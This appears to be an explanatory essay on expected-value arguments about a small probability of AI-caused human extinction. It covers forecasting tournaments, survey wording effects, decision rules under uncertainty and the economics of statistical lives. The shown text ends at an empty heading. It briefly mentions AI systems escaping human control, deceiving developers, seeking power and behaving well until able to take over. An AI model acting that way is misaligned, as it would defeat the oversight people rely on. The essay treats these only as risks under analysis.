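# Expected-value reasoning about a small probability of human extinction from AI, and its critics

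## The argument from a three percent chance of extinction

Some of the people who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) think that it could cause human extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe several ways this might happen. A capable system might pursue a goal its designers did not intend, people might use a working system to do harm, or rival companies and states might deploy systems before anyone can control them. None of these routes requires a machine that hates people. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to give a numerical estimate of how likely they are.

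Many people in the field estimate their p(doom), an informal name for a person's credence that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, gave his as more than 10% within the next decade; Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes the statement to attack it. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, reports that about a week later 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president about the danger. A much lower estimate appears in *ai might kill everyone*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can with their time and money. The post gives a credence in doom of "only a few percent" but still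 urges readers to donate and consider changing careers.

People who change careers because they see a few percent chance of human extinction from AI usually reason from expected value. They multiply the probability by the value of what extinction would destroy, and find that the expected loss is larger than almost any other they could work to prevent. Three percent is a good figure for testing this reasoning because someone who holds it expects humanity to survive but still calculates an enormous expected loss.

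### The terms and the sum

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is as likely as not has a credence of 50% in rain. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so a coin toss that pays $10 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of $5. Expected loss is the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by the loss it would cause. A cyclist with a 2% chance each year of having a $500 bicycle stolen has an expected loss of $10 a year.

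Expected utility is expected value calculated using how good each outcome is, which need not rise in proportion to money or lives. Someone who needs their last $20 to get home may sensibly refuse to bet it on a coin toss that pays $50 or nothing. The toss has an expected value of $25, but being stranded would hurt more than the extra money would help.

The argument centers on expected deaths, which are the probability of extinction multiplied by the number of people alive at the time. StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) cites a UN projection of about 8.3 billion people on July 1, 2026, so a three percent chance of extinction then would mean about 249 million expected deaths. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a slightly lower count of 8.2 billion, which reduces the result to 246 million. The date of extinction affects the result more than the choice of population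 estimate. The UN projects a population of ten billion around 2060, when the same probability would mean 300 million expected deaths.

Nobody should read the 250 million as a forecast. The sum considers two outcomes. With a probability of 97% humanity survives, and with a probability of 3% all 8.3 billion people die. In neither of them do 250 million people die. The number is an average, the one an observer would get from a hundred imaginary Earths with the same odds, three of which lost everyone. (Lesser disasters, in which AI kills some people and spares the rest, are possible too, but the sum leaves them out.)

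The three percent can also combine the probabilities of several steps. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, treats risk as the product of the probability of a hazard, the value of what is exposed to it, and the vulnerability of what is exposed. If the hazard is "AI kills everyone", vulnerability is complete by definition and drops out, but it still matters if the hazard is "an AI system escapes human control". A 6% chance of escape and a 50% chance that an escape kills everyone also yield three percent, and a person could be right about one and badly wrong about the other. Benthall objects that people who call the hazard simply "AI" do not specify which event they mean.

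The outcome is often vague too. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent destruction of humanity's prospects, and Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish two kinds that leave people alive. In an irreversible collapse, survivors permanently lose the capacity to rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, humanity loses its influence over the long-term course of events and any realistic way of regaining it, though people may still live in comfort. A p(doom) often covers all of these. Suppose that someone's three percent is a credence in existential catastrophe, and that extinction makes up a third of it. The expected deaths from extinction are then 83 million, and the rest of the loss can't be counted in deaths. Benthall finds it grimly funny that the AI researcher Samuel Marks speaks of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", and asks what those could be. The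 argument below avoids this difficulty because it concerns only extinction.

### The argument in four premises

1. The probability that AI will cause human extinction is about three percent.
2. If it does, the loss will be at least the life of every living person.
3. People can do something that lowers the probability.
4. People should rank their options by expected value.

Hence a large effort to lower the probability is justified.

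Expected-value reasoning also favours an effort to reduce the risk only if it does more good than the same money and labour would do elsewhere, so someone has to estimate how much the effort would lower the probability of extinction. The mathematician Timothy Gowers gives an example in a blog post of October 2026, *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* Jacob Tsimerman, who had announced a move from mathematics to AI safety just after receiving a Fields Medal, was setting up a Mathematical AI Safety Institute and asked Gowers to join its scientific advisory panel. Gowers agreed because he did not know how worried he ought to be and, with the stakes so high, wanted as many people as possible to think seriously about the question. He writes that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, that is surely worth doing, since the expected number of lives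 saved is over eight million.

The arithmetic works if the 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, a fall from 3% to 2.9%, because a thousandth of 8.3 billion is 8.3 million. A relative cut of 0.1%, a thousandth of the 3%, would save about 249,000 expected lives. The first reading must be the intended one, and on that reading the starting level doesn't affect the result. A fall from 30% to 29.9% saves just as many expected lives. The starting level only limits how much risk can be removed. The argument therefore depends largely on premise 3, and on whether a group of mathematicians could realistically reduce the risk by a tenth of a point. Gowers reports that Tsimerman readily admits that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more, especially in the short term. Tsimerman replies that the problem needs everyone's help.

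Critics of premise 1 think the figure is baseless or far too high. Shendruk argues that no data support such percentages and that they make a wild claim seem scientific. Vermeer argues in a May 2025 article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, that killing every human would be much harder than people assume. A commenter on *ai might kill everyone* guesses that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years is about one in ten million. At that probability, the expected loss is 830 deaths, so eliminating the risk entirely would save no more than 830 lives in expectation. Gowers's reduction of a tenth of a percentage point would be impossible, because the total risk would be smaller than that.

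Premise 2 has fewer opponents because it counts only people who are already alive. The disagreement is about what else to count. On an impersonal view, the lives of possible future people also count, which makes the loss vastly larger, but on a person-affecting view they don't count if our choice determines whether they exist. Other critics want to include the benefits of AI, since an action that lowers the risk may also delay cures and wealth.

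Doubts about premise 3 concern the probability that a given action changes whether the catastrophe happens. For one person or institute, that probability may be so small that the argument starts to resemble Pascal's mugging, a case in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff leads to an absurd choice.

Philosophers tend to object to premise 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists four major challenges to the theory: some outcomes may have infinite or unbounded value; some goods may have no common scale; the evidence may support only a range of probabilities, which is also a problem for premise 1; and a reasonable person may be averse to risk in a way the theory does not allow. Other critics object on moral grounds that a ranking by totals ignores who imposes a risk on whom, and whether the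 people exposed to it agreed. These critics can accept a large effort to reduce the risk and still reject the expected-value reasoning, since they might consider a three percent chance of extinction intolerable whatever the result of the calculation.

### Where the fourth premise comes from

The rule is older than most of the theory around it. In 1662 Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole, of the religious circle around the convent of Port-Royal in France, published a *Logic* whose last chapter deals with judgments about the future. They argue that people go wrong by considering only the size of the good they want or the harm they fear, and forgetting how probable it is. In their example, ten players stake a crown each and one takes the pot. Each player can win nine crowns or lose one, but losing is nine times as probable, so the game is fair. In a lottery the organiser keeps a tenth of the money,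 so the players as a group must lose.

Arnauld and Nicole used the rule mostly to calm people down. They mention a princess who, after hearing that a roof had fallen on some people, would not enter any house until someone had inspected its roof, and people who dread thunder, although lightning kills at most one person in two million. They write that fear should be "Proportionable to the greatness of the danger, and the Probability of the Event". Under the same rule, a three percent chance of human extinction from AI is cause for alarm, because the loss is so much larger than one life and the probability is so much higher than one in two million.

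They made one exception, for infinite goods. The smallest chance of salvation, they held, is worth more than all the happiness of this world put together. Blaise Pascal, who was close to the same circle, argued similarly in the notes now known as his wager that if God may exist and the reward for belief is infinite, betting on God is the better choice at any probability above zero. The extinction argument, at least in the version with four premises, has a finite stake of 8.3 billion lives, so a low enough probability would defeat it.

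Gamblers had a different reason to distrust the rule, which is that money is worth more to some people than to others. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli gave an example in 1738, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells in its entry on expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. A ticket offers an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, so its expected value is 10,000 ducats. It may be sensible for a rich man to pay 9,000 for it, but not for a pauper. Bernoulli proposed averaging the utility of the money instead, and he took utility to grow with the logarithm of a person's wealth. On that scale, a man who owns a million ducats should buy the ticket for 9,000, since the gamble is worth as much to him as having about 1,000,950 for certain. A man who owns 10,000 should refuse, since buying the ticket would leave him with an even chance of 1,000 or 21,000, which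 is worth only as much to him as having 4,583 for certain.

This still leaves the question of why anyone should go by the average, in ducats or in utility. One traditional answer is that over many independent repetitions of the same bet, the average result is overwhelmingly likely to be close to the expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people make many of their decisions only once or a few times, such as choosing a career or a spouse. Extinction is an even harder case, because humanity would have no later years in which to make up the loss, as an insurer does after a bad year.

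John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave a defence in 1944 that needs no repetition. They started from a person's preferences among lotteries, where a lottery is any option that yields its prizes with known probabilities. They then laid down conditions, or axioms, on those preferences, which come to three:

- Ordering: of any two lotteries the person prefers one or is indifferent between them, and the preferences never run in a circle.
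- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the person prefers A to B, then the person also prefers a given chance of A, with C otherwise, to the same chance of B, with C otherwise.

They proved that if a person's preferences meet these conditions, each outcome can be assigned a utility number so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The proof applies to a single choice as well as to repeated ones. It supports advice about how to choose only if rational preferences must meet the conditions, which philosophers dispute. The continuity condition, for example, rules out treating extinction as infinitely bad. If someone prefers getting a dollar to getting nothing, and getting nothing to extinction, they must be willing to accept some tiny chance of extinction in exchange for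 a very good chance of the dollar.

The theorem fixes the utilities except for the choice of zero and unit, which is also how Celsius and Fahrenheit differ. The relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes therefore matter, as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a walker who thinks rain is 60% likely. If she rates walking dry without an umbrella at 10, walking dry with one at 5 and getting wet at 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4, so she should take it. If her ratings are instead 8, 4 and 2, the order is the same but leaving the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4.

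The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms leave open how much worse eight billion deaths are than one. If every death counts equally, a three percent chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 249 million people. If badness grows with the square of the number of deaths, perhaps because even a few survivors could rebuild, the gamble is about 33 times as bad as the certain loss. If it grows with the square root, the gamble is only about a sixth as bad. All three views can satisfy every axiom. Anyone who uses 250 million expected deaths to measure how much the risk matters is therefore making a moral assumption, that each further death adds as much badness as the one before, and has to defend it on moral grounds.

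## Where the probability comes from and how far it can be trusted

The best-known source of the three percent is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast the risk of nuclear war, pandemics, AI disasters and other dangers. About half were experts on one of these subjects, and the rest were superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range predictions. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% probability of extinction from AI by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, which would reduce the expected deaths from about 250 million to 32 million.

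The institute counted a fall in the world's population to below 5,000 as extinction. The famous figure is the median answer of only 29 AI experts, who gave it a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Eighty-eight superforecasters also answered the question.

It is hard to pay people for accurate forecasts of extinction by 2100, because the outcome is decades away and nobody would be alive to check it if extinction occurred. The institute instead used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters also predicted what other participants would say and earned more the closer they came. Those who scored best gave lower probabilities of extinction than the rest. The median was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, though the latter group had only five people. Hadshar warns against reading much into this, because superforecasters are a small social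 group who discuss forecasts with one another, and they did better mainly at predicting other superforecasters.

Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for good ones. Sceptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult to organise, and that an AI system would gain little by hunting down millions of people in remote places. Others replied that there were many possible means, including engineered diseases and nuclear weapons, and that an attempt might need to succeed only once. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and with money on offer for persuading others. The institute later tried again with 22 people who disagreed about AI. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned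 group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

Some of the gap may come from who took part. Commenters on the tournament's announcement point out that 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where AI risk is a common concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts also dropped out. One commenter suspects that the experts willing to spend months arguing about the end of the world were unusually open to strange ideas.

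Some of the shorter-term questions now have answers, and experts did better on those about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172 questions. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability to this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. This is some reason to lean towards the experts' 3%, since people who expect slower progress have less reason to fear AI this century. When the institute asked superforecasters after the tournament to assume that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070, their median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. Across all subjects, though, the two groups were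 about equally accurate, and forecasters' accuracy so far had almost no correlation with their views on extinction.

The two groups also differed less on spending than their percentages would lead one to expect. When the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent such disasters, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### How wording changes the answer

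In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed a far larger group, 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Among those who answered the main version of the extinction question, the median probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" was 5%. A minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

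If the whole outcome were extinction, the median would imply 415 million expected deaths and the mean 1.3 billion. Someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean. The median is less affected by people who exaggerate, but it would still be 5% if everyone who answered above 5% had answered 100%.

Grace's team randomly assigned other respondents to different wordings of the question. One version asked about the same outcome resulting from human inability to control AI systems, and the median rose from 5% to 10%. The narrower outcome can't be more probable, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause the broader one. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Another version added a 100-year deadline, and the median stayed at 5%.

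Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect among college graduates. When asked for a percentage, the graduates gave a median of 5% for extinction from AI. Other graduates first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million, which implies about 550 expected deaths, compared with 415 million at 5%.

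Grace defends the 5% in the *FAQ* of AI Impacts, the project that runs the researcher survey. She argues that someone who means one in a million but feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. Researchers who have thought a lot about the social effects of advanced AI also give figures similar to, or somewhat higher than, those of researchers who have thought little about them. Respondents who had barely considered the subject gave the same median of 5%, which counts against the suspicion that activists drove the result. These are good replies, but nobody seems to have repeated the "1 in X" experiment on AI researchers. Grace also concedes that it is unclear how much of the 5% refers to extinction, since some respondents wrote in about other disasters. She ran the survey again in 2024, and the *FAQ* lists the results as "coming soon".

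Answers vary widely depending on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of around 50% among people who had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject at Harvard and were asked a slightly reworded question. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models the original question. Their median answer was 10%, and nine-tenths of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas the middle nine-tenths of the researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The models' agreement is weak evidence about the risk. Kauk thinks they are probably averaging what people have written, including the results of surveys like Grace's.

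### Estimates in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked them how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the probability of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Slow progress means that AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and rapid progress means that it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

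These figures, like the tournament's figures in the lower half of this table, are for an event less extreme than extinction. Each figure is a median.

| Event and forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction: AI experts, 2022 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction: superforecasters, 2022 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Over 10% of people die: AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
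| Over 10% of people die: superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Over 10% of people die: experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Over 10% of people die: experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In 2022 the AI experts thought a catastrophe on this scale was four times as likely as extinction. If the same ratio held for the 2026 panel, its medians would imply about a 0.5% chance of extinction under slow progress and 2.5% under rapid progress. These conversions are rough because the ratio may well have changed.

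Probability estimates are higher when the threshold for harm is lower than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 experts who considered 24 kinds of AI risk, among them cyberattacks, unemployment and environmental harm. The experts gave 18 of the 24 a more than 10% chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome within five years, which could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Because these figures include outcomes far short of extinction, they should not be multiplied by 8.3 billion lives in an expected-value calculation.

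People who work on the danger full-time give some of the highest estimates. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Most attendees had already decided that the danger was serious enough to work on. For at least some respondents, disempowerment also accounts for much of the figure. One put the probability of extinction itself below 10%.

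### Hubinger's decade

Evan Hubinger's estimate covers a much shorter period than most of these. He gave it in September 2026 in reply to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had written that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Hubinger agreed but put his own estimate at ">10% within the next decade", which runs to September 2036. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes both men correctly but introduces their warnings as being about "this decade". A week later Shendruk quoted Hubinger's words and then restated them as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us by 2030.

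If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would be about 1% a year, or some 4.4% by the end of 2030. For the risk to reach 10% by then, it would have to be 2.4% a year. Hubinger's figure for 2030 may be lower than 4.4%, because he seems to expect the risk to rise over time. GDN Online reports that he called the risk from existing models "low" and worried about future systems that might improve themselves.

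The same conversion turns the tournament experts' 3% between 2022 and 2100 into about 0.04% a year, or 0.4% a decade. Hubinger's 10% a decade is about 27 times that rate, and if it continued it would give a 54% chance of extinction by 2100. Someone who hears "three percent" and "ten percent" without the time periods could easily think the two estimates roughly agree.

Other well-known estimates have no clear deadline or no clear event. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, puts the probability of human extinction at 10% to 20%. It also reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives a 25% probability of things going "really, really badly", which could describe many futures in which nobody dies.

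### Three ways to get a probability

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that governments should not base policy on any of these estimates. They distinguish three ways to estimate a probability: counting how often something has happened, working it out from a model of the causes, and relying on a forecaster's judgment. They think all three fail for extinction from AI.

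The probability of human extinction from AI can't be estimated by counting past cases, as car insurers do with thousands of accidents a year. AI has never caused human extinction, and no one would be alive to record it if it had. An estimate could instead start from how often new technologies have wiped out their makers, which has never happened, or from what happened to other species after more capable ones arrived, which was often bad for them. The result depends largely on which comparison is used, and that choice can't be made from data.

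Forecasts of smaller disasters may help people judge how far to trust estimates of extinction risk. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a project involving Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who identified superforecasters. It uses AI systems to forecast AI disasters of different sizes, from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds up to the loss of a tenth of humanity. People can check the forecasts of the smaller disasters within a few years. The AI forecasters put the probability of the largest disaster at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Accurate forecasts of the smaller disasters would give these figures some support, but not much if extinction would come about in a different way, for example through a system that behaves well until it can take control.

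A causal model breaks the outcome into steps. For asteroids, the steps rest on physics and astronomy. For AI, the best-known attempt is by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, whose first four steps Hadshar sets out. Carlsmith gave a 65% probability that by 2070 it would be possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically. Assuming the earlier steps held in each case, he gave 80% to there being strong incentives to build such systems, 40% to safe versions being much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and 65% to some of these systems seeking power in ways that cause great damage, say over a trillion dollars. The product of the four is about 14%. After further steps, he put the overall probability of a permanent loss of human power at about 5%.

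Each step is still a guess, and errors in the same direction compound. Raising all four of Carlsmith's figures by ten percentage points gives a final probability of 25%, and lowering them all by ten gives 6%. But the model is useful because it helps identify where people disagree. For example, a critic can accept that such systems are coming but reject the engineering claim that safe ones are much harder to build.

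That leaves the judgment of forecasters, who usually earn trust through their record. But a record on ordinary questions is weak evidence of how well someone handles rare events. Tetlock's contests used a quadratic score, which penalises a forecaster by the square of the error. Suppose a forecaster always says 3% for events that happen 0.03% of the time. Those forecasts are a hundred times too high, but on a scale from 0 to 1 they add less than a thousandth of a point to the average penalty per question, so the forecaster could still rank near the top. The results of the 2022 tournament are consistent with this worry, since accuracy on short-range questions had little connection with views on extinction.

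### Objections from Shendruk and Harford

Averaging many people's forecasts can improve on individual judgment when they make different mistakes that partly cancel out. In the tournament, the median forecast was considerably more accurate on the short-range questions than the typical individual was. Shendruk's objection that combining baseless numbers only produces "a single baseless number" is therefore too strong as a general claim. But averaging can't remove a mistake that people share, and experts who read the same essays and attend the same meetings could easily share one.

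Shendruk also objects that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing. A public database lists more than 1,600 incidents, including scams and a self-driving car that struck a child. She may be right, but this doesn't show that the probability is wrong.

Harford objects instead that even an accurate number might not help anyone decide what to do. He retells a story about a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never thought seriously about what form it would take. Even a perfect forecast of the total would not have warned them about laptops and game consoles. Likewise, someone who knew for certain that the risk from AI was 3% would not know whether to worry about engineered diseases, a rogue system or a war. Harford thinks swapping estimates of p(doom) is a poor way to begin a serious conversation. He quotes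 Hinton, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody knows how to estimate it sensibly.

This objection applies mostly to the third premise of the expected-value argument, that people can lower the risk. People can't choose a useful action without knowing how the disaster might happen, or decide how much effort to put into it without some idea of how likely the disaster is.

### Deciding without a number

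Grace replies to critics of the researcher survey that there is no alternative to guessing. In the AI Impacts *FAQ*, she writes that when a government rushes a technology or regulates it carefully, it is betting on the size of the benefits and harms, whether or not anyone has written down the figures.

An example shows what the bet involves. Suppose a donor can pay for a safety programme that would remove a thousandth of the risk of extinction, whatever that risk is. The same money spent on clinics would save 10,000 lives for certain. At a risk of 0.12%, the programme would also save 10,000 lives in expectation. A donor who wants to save as many lives as possible and chooses the clinics is therefore acting as if the risk were below 0.12%. The donor need not name a figure, but has to come down on one side or the other. (Whether such a programme would really remove a thousandth of the risk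 is a separate doubt.)

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that are compatible with a wide range of risk estimates and would be worth having even if the risk were negligible. That is a sensible rule for cheap measures with other benefits, such as better defences against cyberattacks. But it always rules out measures that are worthwhile only if the danger is real, such as an international limit on AI development. For those measures, the rule has the same effect as assuming that the risk is negligible, and Narayanan and Kapoor have not shown that it is.

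The blogger Scott Alexander gives the name "safe uncertainty fallacy" to a cruder version of this argument, which holds that because nobody can predict what will happen, it will be fine. He imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. No one would have past cases or a good model to go on, but it would be odd to conclude that there was no reason to worry. The example shows that ignorance is not evidence of safety, though it is not evidence of danger either. Alexander's critics can say that AI is much more like earlier technologies, which people learned to manage, than like an alien starship.

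Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg offered a more exact argument in 2010, in a paper on risks with low probabilities and high stakes. One of their examples was the fear that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth. When a safety analysis gives a tiny probability, they argue, the chance that the analysis contains a mistake may matter more than the figure in it. If X is the disaster and A is the claim that the analysis is sound, then

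P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A).

Suppose an analysis puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion, and one in a thousand such analyses is seriously wrong. Most of the disaster's overall probability then comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong, unless the disaster is extremely unlikely even in that case.

This is a serious problem for anyone who is confident that the risk from AI is tiny. The commenter in the previous section guessed one in ten million. If there is a 1% chance that the reasoning behind that guess is faulty, and the risk would be 3% in that case, the overall risk is about 0.03%. That is 3,000 times the original guess and implies 2.5 million expected deaths. The argument has much less effect on an estimate of 3%, which a 1% chance of error can change by at most one percentage point. It also requires guessing how likely the disaster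 is if the analysis is wrong, and Shendruk would ask where that guess comes from.

### Using a range

Axios notes that inside an AI lab, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. An imprecise probability makes that uncertainty explicit by giving a range when the evidence does not support a single number. For someone who considers any probability of extinction from AI between 0.1% and 20% defensible, the expected deaths range from 8.3 million to about 1.7 billion.

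The ranking of options can change within such a range. The donor's safety programme would save 8,300 lives in expectation if the risk is 0.1%, which is fewer than the clinics would save, but 1.66 million if the risk is 20%. Philosophers and economists have proposed several rules for choosing in this situation.

Maximin, the most cautious rule, compares the options by their worst expected result anywhere in the range. Whichever option the donor picks, the expected outcome for the world is worst if the risk is 20%, and at that risk the programme saves far more people than the clinics. In this example, maximin therefore favours the programme, just as certainty that the risk is 20% would. This holds only if the donor applies the rule to how the world turns out. If the donor applied it only to the lives each gift saves, it would favour the clinics, because the programme's worst result would be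 8,300.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested averaging the worst and best cases, with weights that reflect how pessimistic the person is. Putting about 15% of the weight on the 20% figure and 85% on the 0.1% figure gives roughly 3%. A person who says "three percent" to summarize a wide range might be doing something like this without noticing. Since the weights depend on temperament, another person with the same evidence could reasonably arrive at 1% or 10%.

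More permissive rules allow several answers. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that an option is acceptable if it is best at some probability in the range, so both the programme and the clinics are acceptable. A looser rule, called maximality, excludes an option only if some other option beats it at every probability in the range. Suppose the donor splits the money, and the division wastes enough that the clinics' half saves 4,800 lives instead of 5,000. The split isn't the best choice at any probability, so Levi's rule excludes it. But maximality allows it, because the clinics beat it only when the risk is low and the programme beats it only when the risk is higher.

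Permissive rules can let people pass up a sure gain. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines someone with a very wide probability range for a claim who is offered two bets, one after the other. One bet wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false, and the other does the reverse. Taking both guarantees $5, but each bet has a negative expected value at some probability in the range, so a permissive rule allows the person to refuse both. Elga concludes that a rational person should have a single probability for every claim. Defenders of ranges reply that someone who sees both offers coming can plan to accept them together.

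The choice of range matters at least as much as the choice of rule. If the lower limit were 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the programme would save more lives than the clinics at every probability in the range, and all of these rules would recommend it. Even the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% is above that limit. A critic who thinks the evidence allows a probability of one in ten million would set the limit far lower, and permissive rules would then allow choosing the clinics. People who use a range therefore still have to argue about which probabilities are too low or too high to include.

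### What an average of three percent can hide

A 3% credence in extinction can come from very different beliefs. One person may think that every plausible future carries about a 3% risk. Another may think there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 29%. Both have an overall credence of 3%, so they calculate the same expected deaths.

The two people should react differently to new evidence. Suppose an AI system deceives its developers in a way that is five times as likely in the dangerous world as in the safe one. By Bayes' rule, the second person's credence in the dangerous world rises from 10% to about 36%, and their estimate of the overall risk rises to about 10%. The first person's estimate doesn't include a dangerous world, so it may stay near 3%. Research that could tell the two worlds apart is therefore worth much more to the second person, who would probably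 learn that most of the effort to reduce the risk was unnecessary but might learn that far more was needed.

The 2026 panel's forecasts have the same structure. If rapid progress had a one in eight chance and slow progress a seven in eight chance, the panel's medians of 10% and 2% would average to 3%, although neither scenario has a 3% risk. A government that believed this could prepare strict limits on AI in advance and impose them only if progress turned out to be rapid. This would work only if the government recognised rapid progress in time to act.

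## The expected loss counted in living people and in money

A government cannot work out how much to spend from a figure of 249 million expected deaths alone. Governments face a smaller version of this problem when they decide whether a safer road is worth its cost, and they handle it by putting a price on small reductions in the risk of death. Several economists have applied that price to AI. They mostly count only people already alive, so a reader can accept their results without holding any view about future generations.

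### The value of a statistical life

If each of the 10,000 people in a town would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. It is based on what people would pay to avoid a small risk, not on what they would accept in exchange for certain death. A lecture on the Australian Treasury's website, *The economics of human extinction* (2026), stresses that it is not the price of any particular person's life.

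Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe how researchers estimate the value of a statistical life. Some ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of dying. Others look at what people spend on bicycle helmets and smoke alarms, or at how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. For 2021, the US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

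A single figure for the value of saving a life helps an agency avoid waste. If it spends $50 million per life saved on one road while ignoring a junction where $2 million would save a life, it could save more people with the same money. The figure also has legal force in the United States, where presidents since Ronald Reagan have required agencies to compare the costs and benefits of major regulations.

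### Jones's calculation

The economist Charles Jones applied the figure to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 a person. That is more than annual economic output per person in the United States, which is about $86,000 according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school.

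For a 3% risk, the same calculation gives $300,000 a person, or about three and a half years of output per person. Spread over 20 years, that is $15,000 a year, about 17% of annual output. These amounts are the most it would be worth paying to eliminate the risk. A programme that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth a tenth as much.

Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States gave up nearly 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything it produces in a year, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. A 3% risk is ten times as large, so simple scaling would suggest giving up 40% of a year's GDP. Jones doesn't go that far, and notes there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. An earlier study by Jones and two colleagues, which assumed a mortality rate of 0.44%, found that Americans should have been willing to pay 28% of GDP to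 avoid the pandemic altogether.

The economist Judith Chevalier points out a weakness in the comparison in her published comment, *Existential AI risk* (2025). People who stayed at home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves, and a government could give vaccines to its own citizens first. But a country that pays to prevent extinction protects everyone else as much as its own citizens.

### How the model works

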